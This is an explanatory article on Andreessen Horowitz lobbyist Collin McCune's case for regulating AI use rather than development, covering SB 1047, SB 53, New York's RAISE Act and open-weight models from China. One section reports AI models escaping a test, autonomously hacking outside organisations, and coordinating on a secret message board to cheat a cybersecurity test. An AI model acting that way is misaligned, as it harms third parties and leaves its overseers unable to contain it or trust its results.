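# Collin McCune on open-source AI and the regulation of model developers

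## McCune's role and the licensing proposals of 2023

Collin McCune is head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm also known as a16z. He lobbies lawmakers in Washington and the state capitals, and his subjects have included artificial intelligence since 2023. McCune argues that the law should punish people who do harm with AI and leave companies largely free to build models and release them openly. His opponents, who include AI safety organisations and some state legislators, want to impose legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. The dispute dates from 2023, when executives of AI companies asked the US Senate for regulation and two senators proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence.

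### From Congress to a16z

McCune worked on the staff of the House of Representatives before becoming a lobbyist. The disclosures in ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* list a post with Representative Bill Shuster in 2013, then jobs at the transportation and rules committees, and finally a job as deputy staff director of the Financial Services Committee, which McCune left in 2022. The firm's biography, a16z's *Collin McCune*, mentions work for that committee on the $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law of 2020 and on bills about digital assets.

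Schwartz (2022), in *Unlike Washington, Andreessen Horowitz has a plan to push forward crypto legislation*, reported that McCune joined a16z through its cryptocurrency arm in early November 2022, just as the exchange FTX began to collapse. McCune told Schwartz that FTX looked like "a classic case of fraud" and had written on Twitter that the technology was not to blame. The firm later made the same distinction between a wrongdoer and a tool in its position on AI.

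McCune now oversees political and policy strategy for the whole firm. He ranks below Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer, whose duties include government affairs, according to CSIS's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026). Matt Perault, a former Facebook employee, joined in November 2024 and leads on AI policy. The three often sign papers together, and McCune and Perault give joint interviews, so some positions attributed to McCune are shared with his colleagues.

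The evidence of McCune's influence is testimony, most of it anonymous. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) cited current and former aides who described Andreessen Horowitz as "the first outside call" for senior White House officials and Republican congressional staff weighing AI measures, and McCune as their "sounding board". *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*, a fuller version that Foresight News compiled in translation from Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), describes Republicans considering in December 2025 whether to use a defence bill to block state AI laws. A senior Republican aide said that McCune was the first person called outside government, and that he offered support and helped to coordinate with David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, and with two senior Republicans in Congress. After the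 attempt failed, President Trump pursued the same goal through an executive order, which a source close to the White House said the firm had helped to draft.

In Birnbaum and Seddiq's article, an unnamed former White House official says the firm has a veto over nearly every AI proposal. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes corporate influence in government, applies the remark to McCune personally in a 2026 profile of Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's two founders. The first version is more reliable, since the profile is second-hand and Bloomberg's English text has "the firm" as its subject where the remark appears. Either version is one person's judgement. The White House replied that only Trump holds a veto over policy, and McCune replied that nobody else in the administration had made AI policy.

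This picture may also be out of date. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Sriram Krishnan, an adviser and former a16z partner, was about to leave. The same month, Masnick (2026), a long-standing critic of the founders, wrote that the president they had backed was now shutting AI down.

### What the firm stands to gain

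The firm profits when the companies it partly owns grow. Birnbaum and Seddiq put its assets at $90 billion in January 2026, with AI holdings that range from young companies such as Cursor to OpenAI and Meta. The Revolving Door Project counts investments in more than 142 AI companies and estimates that about 40 percent of the firm's new capital in 2026 went to AI. Part of the firm's financial interest is in open release. In December 2023 a16z led a funding round for Mistral AI, a French developer that lets anyone download many of its models, and it later backed Black Forest Labs, which has done the same with image generators. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, which for years was the best-known American company to give its models away. But the firm also has a stake in OpenAI, which keeps its leading models on its own servers, so the portfolio as a whole does not depend on openness.

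The firm presents its politics as a defence of small companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) used "Little Tech" to mean startups rather than established giants. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules so that new rivals cannot meet them. They promised to support politicians who favoured Little Tech and oppose those who did not, whatever their party.

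Critics doubt that a16z, which owns shares in OpenAI and Meta, can speak for small developers. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill, told Bloomberg that he had asked the firm's policy team how the bill should define a "small" developer. He said the team proposed a limit of $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products, which would have classed practically every company as small. Bores has reason to be critical of the firm, because its founders helped pay for a campaign to keep him out of Congress. Ramaswamy's reply to the general criticism is that large companies can accept compromises on regulation because they have the lawyers and budgets to comply, while a few people in a garage do not.

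That campaign ran through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. When it started in August 2025, McCune said on X that the firm would use it to support politicians who understood the promise of AI (Fortune, 2025). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of campaign money, records $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz personally gave $50 million of the money raised, in four gifts of $12.5 million each. The Revolving Door Project lists $25 million from Andreessen and another $50 million from the firm, but probably counts some of the same gifts twice.

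The results were poor. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the AI networks on both sides had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the largest general-election bet failed.

### McCune's answer to the charge of self-interest

McCune raises the charge himself in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a joint interview with Perault from September 2025. He says that he tells lawmakers "our interests are aligned with the United States of America's interest", and admits that it sounds like a sales pitch. He reasons that the founders a16z funds will create jobs, strengthen national security and drive the economy. Perault argues in more detail that, because the firm's funds run for ten years, it loses money if people come to see AI products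 as scams or as bad for their communities.

Perault's point explains why an investor would want products that customers trust. It applies less to harm to people who never bought the product, such as fraud victims, because the investor doesn't bear those losses unless a law or a public backlash forces it to. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about who should bear them.

McCune's other answer is that his opponents started earlier and have more money. He said that effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as a grave risk, had spent ten years influencing think tanks and nonprofits. He also said that industry's political spending "is dwarfed" by theirs, and that he and Perault were "playing catch up".

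The figures on total giving support him. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave about $336 million in AI safety grants from 2017 to roughly the end of 2023. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. By comparison, a16z spent $6.24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects from 2023 to 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project.

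The comparison is uneven, though, because the grant totals cover technical research, such as studies of how neural networks work, as well as advocacy, and neither list separates the two. Most of the growth also came late. In 2023, the year McCune says fear took hold of Congress, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on all its AI safety work.

Neither side's election spending dwarfed the other's. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June 2026 groups favouring lighter rules had spent $22 million and groups favouring safety rules nearly $28 million. Over the whole cycle, Leading the Future's $37.6 million exceeded the $23.3 million that Citation Needed's *Public First* records for its main rival. Anthropic, the AI company that supplied much of the rival's money, also gave $20 million to the rival's parent organisation, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the gift from being spent on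 elections. McCune is therefore right about the head start and about philanthropy as a whole, but his claim does not hold for money spent directly on politics.

### The terms of the dispute

Suppose a company trains a model that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. A scammer uses it to call a grandmother in her grandson's voice and ask for bail money.

The company's model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the imitations sound right. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The company can keep them on its own servers and sell access, which lets it cut off the swindler. If it publishes them instead, the model is open-weight. The swindler can then download a copy, remove any safeguards and run it at home, and the company cannot take the copy back. A student with an idea for a speech aid can download it too. McCune usually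 says "open source", a term that strictly also requires openness about the code and the training data.

A use rule applies to the swindler, whose call is fraud with or without AI. A development rule applies to the company, which might have to test the model for voice fraud or publish a safety report before anyone makes a call. Under developer liability, the grandmother could sue the company for her loss even though the swindler caused it. Licensing goes furthest because the company would need an agency's permission before it could build or release the model.

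McCune and Perault want laws that regulate the use of AI and oppose most laws that regulate its development. Perault complains in the a16z interview that people hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" as a call for no regulation, and McCune says he cannot think of a case in which the firm has argued for none. Use rules work only if someone can find the swindler, who may be abroad, whereas the company that developed the model has a known address. Development rules, however, also burden the honest five-person company, even before anything has gone wrong.

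### The hearings, the licence proposal and the executive order

In McCune's account, the conversation about regulating AI began in early 2023 and took off that autumn, when "some major CEOs" told Senate hearings that they wanted regulation and speculated about catastrophe. He says lawmakers "absolutely freaked out". The Biden executive order followed, and in his view it led to the state bills he opposes.

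Sam Altman's earlier testimony best fits this description. On 16 May 2023 Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the technology could go badly wrong and proposed an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects. At the same hearing Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI and advised against regulating the technology itself, a position close to a16z's current one. Large companies were therefore on both sides of the question from the start, which complicates any account of licensing as simply the incumbents' plan.

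On 25 July Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a biological attack. McCune's paraphrase of the testimony, "we're gonna all be dead in five years", exaggerates real warnings like this one.

On 8 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework also called for companies to be liable for harm their models cause. Four days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing at a hearing, while Nvidia's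 chief scientist, William Dally, told the senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. Congress never turned the framework into law. Perault correctly recalls that both government and industry proposed licences. OpenAI's leaders had also made the comparison with nuclear power that he and McCune attack, when they suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

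President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It did not require companies to get a licence, but it used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make them report to the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That was about five times the outside estimates for GPT-4. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23. Companies above the threshold had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of safety tests. In the telephone fraud example, a small company with a voice model would have had nothing to report. Under the senators' framework, it might have needed a licence if a regulator had classed voice imitation as high-risk. McCune also remembers talk of bans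 on open source, but the order's only action on open weights was to commission a study. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

McCune's sequence is partly right. The order did shape state bills, including California's SB 1047 of 2024, which used the same figure of 10^26. But autumn hearings cannot have prompted the order, because the White House had announced in July that it was preparing one. It made that announcement while presenting voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. Perault cites the negotiation of those commitments as the moment when startups were not represented.

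McCune's most serious claim is that he was in the room when "very, very powerful people" in the Biden administration told Andreessen and Horowitz that only two or three companies would be able to compete in AI, and that government would control those few tightly, almost as an arm of the state. The only evidence for this is the word of the three men, who all work for a16z, and McCune does not say which official made the remark. Horowitz has said, in a podcast that Masnick quotes, that the founders met the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary, among others. The meeting probably took place during the 2024 trip to Washington that Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025) describes. If so, it came after the hearings and the order, and can explain the firm's turn against Biden but not the events of 2023.

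The administration's public acts suggest that it did not plan to limit frontier AI to a few companies. In September 2023 eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments, including Stability AI, a startup known for releasing its weights, and the executive order directed agencies to promote competition in AI and help small developers. An official could still have said in private what McCune reports, and several people in government did expect the cost of computing to leave few companies at the frontier. But expecting that outcome is different from planning to bring it about, and only people at the firm have described such a plan.

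## 2024 and 2025: developer liability and the case for regulating use

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophe. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) cited the bill as an example of lawmakers treating every new technology company like a social media giant. He wrote that it banned open source, demanded virtually impossible audits, assigned "expansive liability" and passed "with nearly unanimous support". He added that some versions would have burdened research labs, individual coders and hobbyists as heavily as large companies.

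### What SB 1047 required

McCune's description of the vote matches only the first vote, in May 2024, when the Senate passed an early version of the bill 32 to 1. In August, the Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16, according to the official record. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office the same day, lists the count as 49 to 15. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by about three to one.

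The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), did not ban open source, but it set a condition on the open release of the few models above its thresholds. Developers had to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not weights that others had already downloaded. The bill also forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own conduct that would be a crime if a person did it; or something equally grave. The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, told developers that they could open-source any model after testing its safety and making a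 reasonable judgement about its risks. But a developer who found that others could use the model to cause critical harm would have had to keep the weights private.

McCune's complaint about impossible demands fits the bill's first draft better. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, let a developer avoid the main duties only by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The developer had to account for changes others might make to the model after training. Nobody knows how to prove such a negative, and by August the legislature had replaced the test with a duty of reasonable care.

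The audits required by the final text were premature, though not impossible. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked a developer's compliance with the act each year, but the state's rules for auditors were not due until January 2027. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in mid-2024, scheduled the first audits for 2028. When the legislature considered a successor bill in 2025, the committee proposed waiting until 2030 so that "the nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow.

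McCune has a better case on liability. The attorney general could have sought uncapped damages, including for harm that a stranger caused with a copy of the model. But only the attorney general could have sued for breaches of the safety duties, and developers would not have been liable for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. For a first violation, civil penalties could not have exceeded 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and for later violations the limit would have been 30 percent.

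His claim about small developers is partly true of the early versions. The February draft set no minimum training cost and covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the same test in the March version. A university lab that reached that level of performance cheaply would have had to comply. The bill applied less clearly to hobbyists, because even the first draft excluded end users and people who build applications on other companies' models. By July, a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's advice to clients (2024).

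Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly overlap with McCune's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is close to a16z's view. But he also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for regulating more developers.

### Three developers under the final thresholds

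The final bill covered a new model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The cases below assume that all the money is spent on computing, at $1 million per 10^24 operations, the rate implied by the thresholds for new models.

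| Developer | Computing power assumed | Result under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-person firm spending $200,000 to adapt an open model | 2 × 10^23 operations | No developer duties; 150 times below the computing threshold |
| Lab spending $15 million to adapt an open model | 1.5 × 10^25 operations | No developer duties; above the cost threshold but at half the computing threshold |
| Lab spending $150 million to train its own model | 1.5 × 10^26 operations | Full duties |

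The middle case depends on the price of computing. If the price halved, $15 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and the lab would become a developer under the bill if the open model was itself above the thresholds. Meta's largest open model in 2024, Llama 3.1, did not meet them because Meta had trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The third lab would have had to secure its weights, publish a safety protocol before training, test the model before release and report serious incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It could have faced civil penalties of up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, plus damages.

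The "five-person business" that McCune defends in his essay would thus have had no obligations under SB 1047 as passed. In the a16z interview, Perault says people often reassure him that a proposal "just applies to three or five companies". He replies that the firm wants many companies at the frontier, including new ones. That is a coherent reason to oppose SB 1047, but it concerns startups that can spend more than $100 million on one model.

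### McCune's alternative

McCune notes that a company that builds with AI must already obey the statutes on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and national security. He accepts new rules where those statutes leave "real gaps", if the rules target the use of AI and the people who misuse it. He argues that regulators should carry the burden of proof, so that a new product is legal "unless clearly shown to be dangerous" and founders don't have to justify themselves before they start.

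Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, adds a plan for enforcement. He argues that prosecutors need technical training, agencies need to share information, and any new law should address a risk supported by evidence and do more good than harm. He compares a model to a hammer because the law punishes someone who hits a person with a hammer but does not prescribe how to make one.

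The burden of proof matters because regulators can show that a model is dangerous only if somebody has tested it, and the developer is often the only one able to do so before release. SB 1047 would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Without such a duty, regulators depend on what companies volunteer or on evidence from harm that has already happened, which comes too late in the case of rare disasters.

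Two of McCune's own comparisons also fit his rule badly. He wants startups to be able to experiment as in medical trials, but in the United States a company generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before testing a new drug on people. He also says a patchwork of rules held back early aviation until the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 centralised regulation, but that law subjected aircraft designs to federal certification and required airlines to get permission to operate.

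His economic argument is that compliance has a large fixed cost. If a rule costs every developer $200,000 a year in lawyers and paperwork, that equals the whole budget of the five-person firm in the first case and about 0.13 percent of what the third lab spends on training. McCune cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Since then, he writes, more than a thousand community banks have closed while the biggest banks have grown.

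Research on banking supports the idea that compliance costs weigh more on small banks, but gives less support to blaming Dodd-Frank for their disappearance. In *Scale Matters* (2016), Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that compliance took 8.7 percent of non-interest spending at banks with under $100 million in assets, against 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. But small banks were disappearing long before 2010. The United States had about 18,000 federally insured banks and savings institutions in the mid-1980s and fewer than 7,700 by the end of 2010, largely because banks merged once states and Congress let them operate across wider areas. New banks also stopped opening after the crisis. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated that at least three quarters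 of the drop in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak. Dodd-Frank may have sped up the decline, but McCune cannot attribute all the closures to it.

### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado passed a different kind of law in 2024, covering AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most users also had to carry out impact assessments. Perault argues in the a16z interview that a startup without a lawyer cannot easily tell whether its product counts as high-risk, and that an assessment may not remove any bias. He prefers an alternative that legislators introduced at a special session in August 2025, which would have stated that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal. He says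 this approach targets the problem directly.

Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants and marks down women over fifty. Under the direct ban, a rejected applicant can complain to the attorney general, but she must first suspect the software, having seen only a rejection. An impact assessment might have led the employer to compare scores by age and sex before anyone applied, and it would leave a document for investigators, though it might also go unread. The two approaches are compatible, and since discrimination was already illegal, the ban alone would mostly have clarified existing law.

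Colorado's law also complicates the distinction between regulating use and regulating development. Foley & Lardner contrasted it with SB 1047 because the Colorado law regulated AI by its application, which is what a16z asks for. Perault objects to duties that apply before anyone has suffered harm, regardless of who bears them. McCune offers a political explanation in the same interview, saying that lawmakers who could not pass rules on privacy, content moderation or algorithmic bias are now trying to pass them as AI rules.

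Colorado's legislature kept the law but postponed it to June 2026. In December 2025, The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* reported that Governor Jared Polis had convened a working group to propose softening it.

### Who pays after the harm

McCune says nobody has given a fair rebuttal to the idea that regulating use is enough, but legal scholars had set out the elements of one decades before. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the threat of a lawsuit works well when the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, and when suing is cheaper than supervising everyone. It works badly when wrongdoers cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape suit. Both weaknesses apply to the telephone swindler, who may be out of reach or may have spent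 the money. Hardly any individual could pay for damage on the scale of SB 1047's critical harms.

Perault answers the complaint that penalties come too late by saying that this "is how our legal system is designed". He compares rules made in advance to arresting a man because a computer predicts that he will commit a crime. The comparison is a good argument against surveillance of individuals but a weaker one against safety rules for products. Every hotel must follow a fire code, even if nobody suspects its owner of arson. His proposal to train and equip prosecutors would help them find more swindlers, but it would not help victims recover money from swindlers who have none.

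Critics also argue that the developer can often prevent misuse more easily than anyone else. The voice company could refuse to copy a voice without proof of consent, whereas the grandmother can do little except hang up. But a company that is liable for what strangers do with its model may turn away honest users as well, or decline to publish its weights. The argument for developer liability is therefore strongest where an easy precaution exists and the company still controls the model. SB 1047 would not have helped the grandmother, because her loss is far below the bill's $500 million threshold.

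Perault does not assume that existing law will always be enough. Asked whether some future advance might make rules on use inadequate, he called it conceivable and said of existing law, "It's probably not where we end."

### When nobody misuses the model

In July 2026, harm came from models that no customer was using. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). Anthropic's models had escaped a test and acted on their own, according to ABC News (*Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). By August, Meta had also disclosed autonomous hacking (ABC News, *A concern to all*, 2026).

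Hacking law is poorly suited to such cases. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. A model is not a legal person, and engineers who did not know what their agents were doing did not intend a break-in. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against a company that found out and let the agents continue.

Victims have a better chance under negligence law, because it does not require intent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had stopped answering a cybersecurity test and were using a secret message board to plan how to cheat.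 A victim's lawyer could argue that the delay was careless. But California courts generally do not award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, so a hacked company whose only loss was the cost of an investigation might recover nothing.

McCune's essay and the joint interview predate these events. His principle could still apply if a court or legislature treated a company's test of its own agents as a use of AI. But a penalty after the break-in would not have contained the agents, and containment is part of model development. SB 1047 would have required developers of models above its thresholds to have protections against misuse and a means of shutdown in place before training began. Its 72-hour reporting deadline would have applied only if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and would have started when the company learned of the incident.

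### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law requires no audits, has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. The lab that spent $150 million on training would have to publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents, but would need a risk plan only once it passed the revenue threshold. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophe. A break-in that harmed only computers might not qualify unless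 the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly, ended up similar to the California law. In his essay, McCune had described it as a barrier comparable to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for a softer bill and signed it in December after legislators agreed to adopt California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Bores says a16z's policy team once suggested a revenue limit 100 times as high to him. Under the law, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

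The same month, a16z published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. It is written in the firm's name, so it is evidence of a16z's position and not of McCune's own. Its first item would punish harmful uses of AI. Another would preserve state courts' power to hear injury claims, so negligence suits like the ones above would still be possible. The roadmap would also impose duties that apply before any harm occurs, requiring services to provide parental controls and prepare procedures for users who talk of suicide.

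The fourth item would regulate development by requiring developers of base models, the general models on which others build, to disclose each model's maker, release date, intended uses and licence terms, the period its training data covers, and the languages and kinds of input and output it supports. Less powerful models would be exempt. SB 53 already requires much of this information with each new frontier model. The roadmap leaves out SB 53's requirements for large developers to publish a risk plan and summarise their risk assessments. It proposes instead that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, but does not say that developers would have to submit their models.

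## 2025 and 2026: open-weight models, competition and China

California's SB 53 leaves companies free to publish a model's weights, and McCune wants the rest of American law to do the same. He argues that open-weight models help competition, because a small firm can download one instead of training its own or depending on a larger rival. He also argues that they serve national security, because restricting them would not keep the technology from China and would send foreign customers to Chinese companies. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the two arguments conflict.

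### Building on someone else's model

McCune's clearest statement on competition is in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, where Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote that open-source models "promote innovation and competition by reducing barriers to entry". In the joint interview, Perault makes the point about competition, while McCune talks mostly about China.

The saving is large, since in the earlier examples an adaptation cost $200,000 and a training run cost $150 million. A small firm could instead rent a closed model, but its supplier might also be its competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A supplier cannot cut off a firm's access to a model in this way if the firm has its own copy of the weights.

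Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a small firm would probably rent the model from a hosting company, though it could choose among several. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leading model on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good deployment tools.

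Even so, one of a16z's investments supports the argument. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and now belongs to SpaceX, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The American startup could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic because Kimi's Chinese developer had given the model away.

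### What DeepSeek showed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones. Erik Torenberg, the host of the a16z interview, says people had feared that open release would give AI to China, but DeepSeek showed that the Chinese "just have it anyways". McCune answers "Exactly right" and rejects the idea that the United States could lock the technology down. He also argues that Washington must choose whether the world uses American or Chinese products, because the more it restricts American ones, the more Chinese companies will "take a land grab".

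DeepSeek is good evidence that Chinese companies can build strong models without waiting for an American company to publish one. It is weaker evidence that export controls have no effect, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the American embargo on advanced chips, not money.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutes linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's Llama to gather and process military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not enforce this on downloaded copies. McCune says in the interview that it is "very important" to keep powerful American technology from the Chinese army, and also that open source has no walls. He does not explain how to keep the technology from the army while releasing models openly. One way would be to restrict chips and the most capable closed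 models while allowing the release of weaker ones, but he says the firm has spent most of its time on rules for models and their use rather than on export controls.

The argument about influence is also only partly convincing. A country that supplies the world's models gains customers and prestige, but it has less control over published weights than over a service it runs. For example, in February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and published the retrained model.

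### Export controls on models

McCune has a narrower worry about export controls, which forbid companies to send certain goods or technology abroad without a licence. Anyone in the world can download published weights, so a rule against exporting a model to China in practice forbids publishing its weights. McCune supports limits on outbound investment, meaning American private investment in Chinese companies, but fears that bills on the subject could "inadvertently ban" the open release of American models.

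He names no bill, but one that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 fits the description. It would have banned American investment in Chinese AI and the export of AI technology to China. Congress did not pass it. Also in January 2025, the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the most powerful closed models' weights. The rule exempted open weights on the grounds that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026, *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. McCune is therefore right about how a careless export control would work, but the one federal rule that restricted weights did not work that way.

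### From the 2024 report to the AI Action Plan

The study of open weights that Biden ordered in 2023 came out in July 2024. In it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being. The agency found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, and it wanted the government to be ready to act if the evidence changed. The report was more guarded than Ramaswamy and Perault suggest when they present it as a rebuttal of claims about risk.

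The recommendations McCune co-signed in March 2025 went to the White House as it prepared a national plan for AI. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked the federal government to support open models, lead on rules for models, and create a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give startups and researchers access to computing power, data and evaluation tools. They cited DeepSeek R1 as a warning that other countries could catch up if the United States did not put competitiveness first.

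The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models on the grounds that startups can use them without depending on a closed provider and that they could become global standards. McCune makes both arguments. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models. McCune says in the interview that it "turned the conversation on its head", from safety "with a splash of innovation" to winning while keeping people safe. He values it mainly as a signal to Congress and foreign governments. The plan's agreement with McCune doesn't prove that a16z shaped it, since the White House received more than 10,000 comments. Perault says that support for open models had already begun to grow by the end of Biden's term.

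### The summer of 2026

A year later, parts of the same administration wanted to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the country. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four earlier attempts, in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence, and separately drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their models. Security officials considered an advisory against using the models. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four.

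Kimi K3 revived the idea. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. A White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and copied American models (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*); Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The alleged copying was by distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot denied it, and that the researcher Nathan Lambert thought Anthropic's Fable 5, the supposed source, had come out too late to have had much effect. Officials floated measures including emergency powers over commercial transactions, a ban on Chinese models in government systems and compulsory disclosure.

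These measures targeted Chinese models, not open release. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, defends open models and ordinary distillation but condemns covert copying on an industrial scale. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, saw a wider threat and wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

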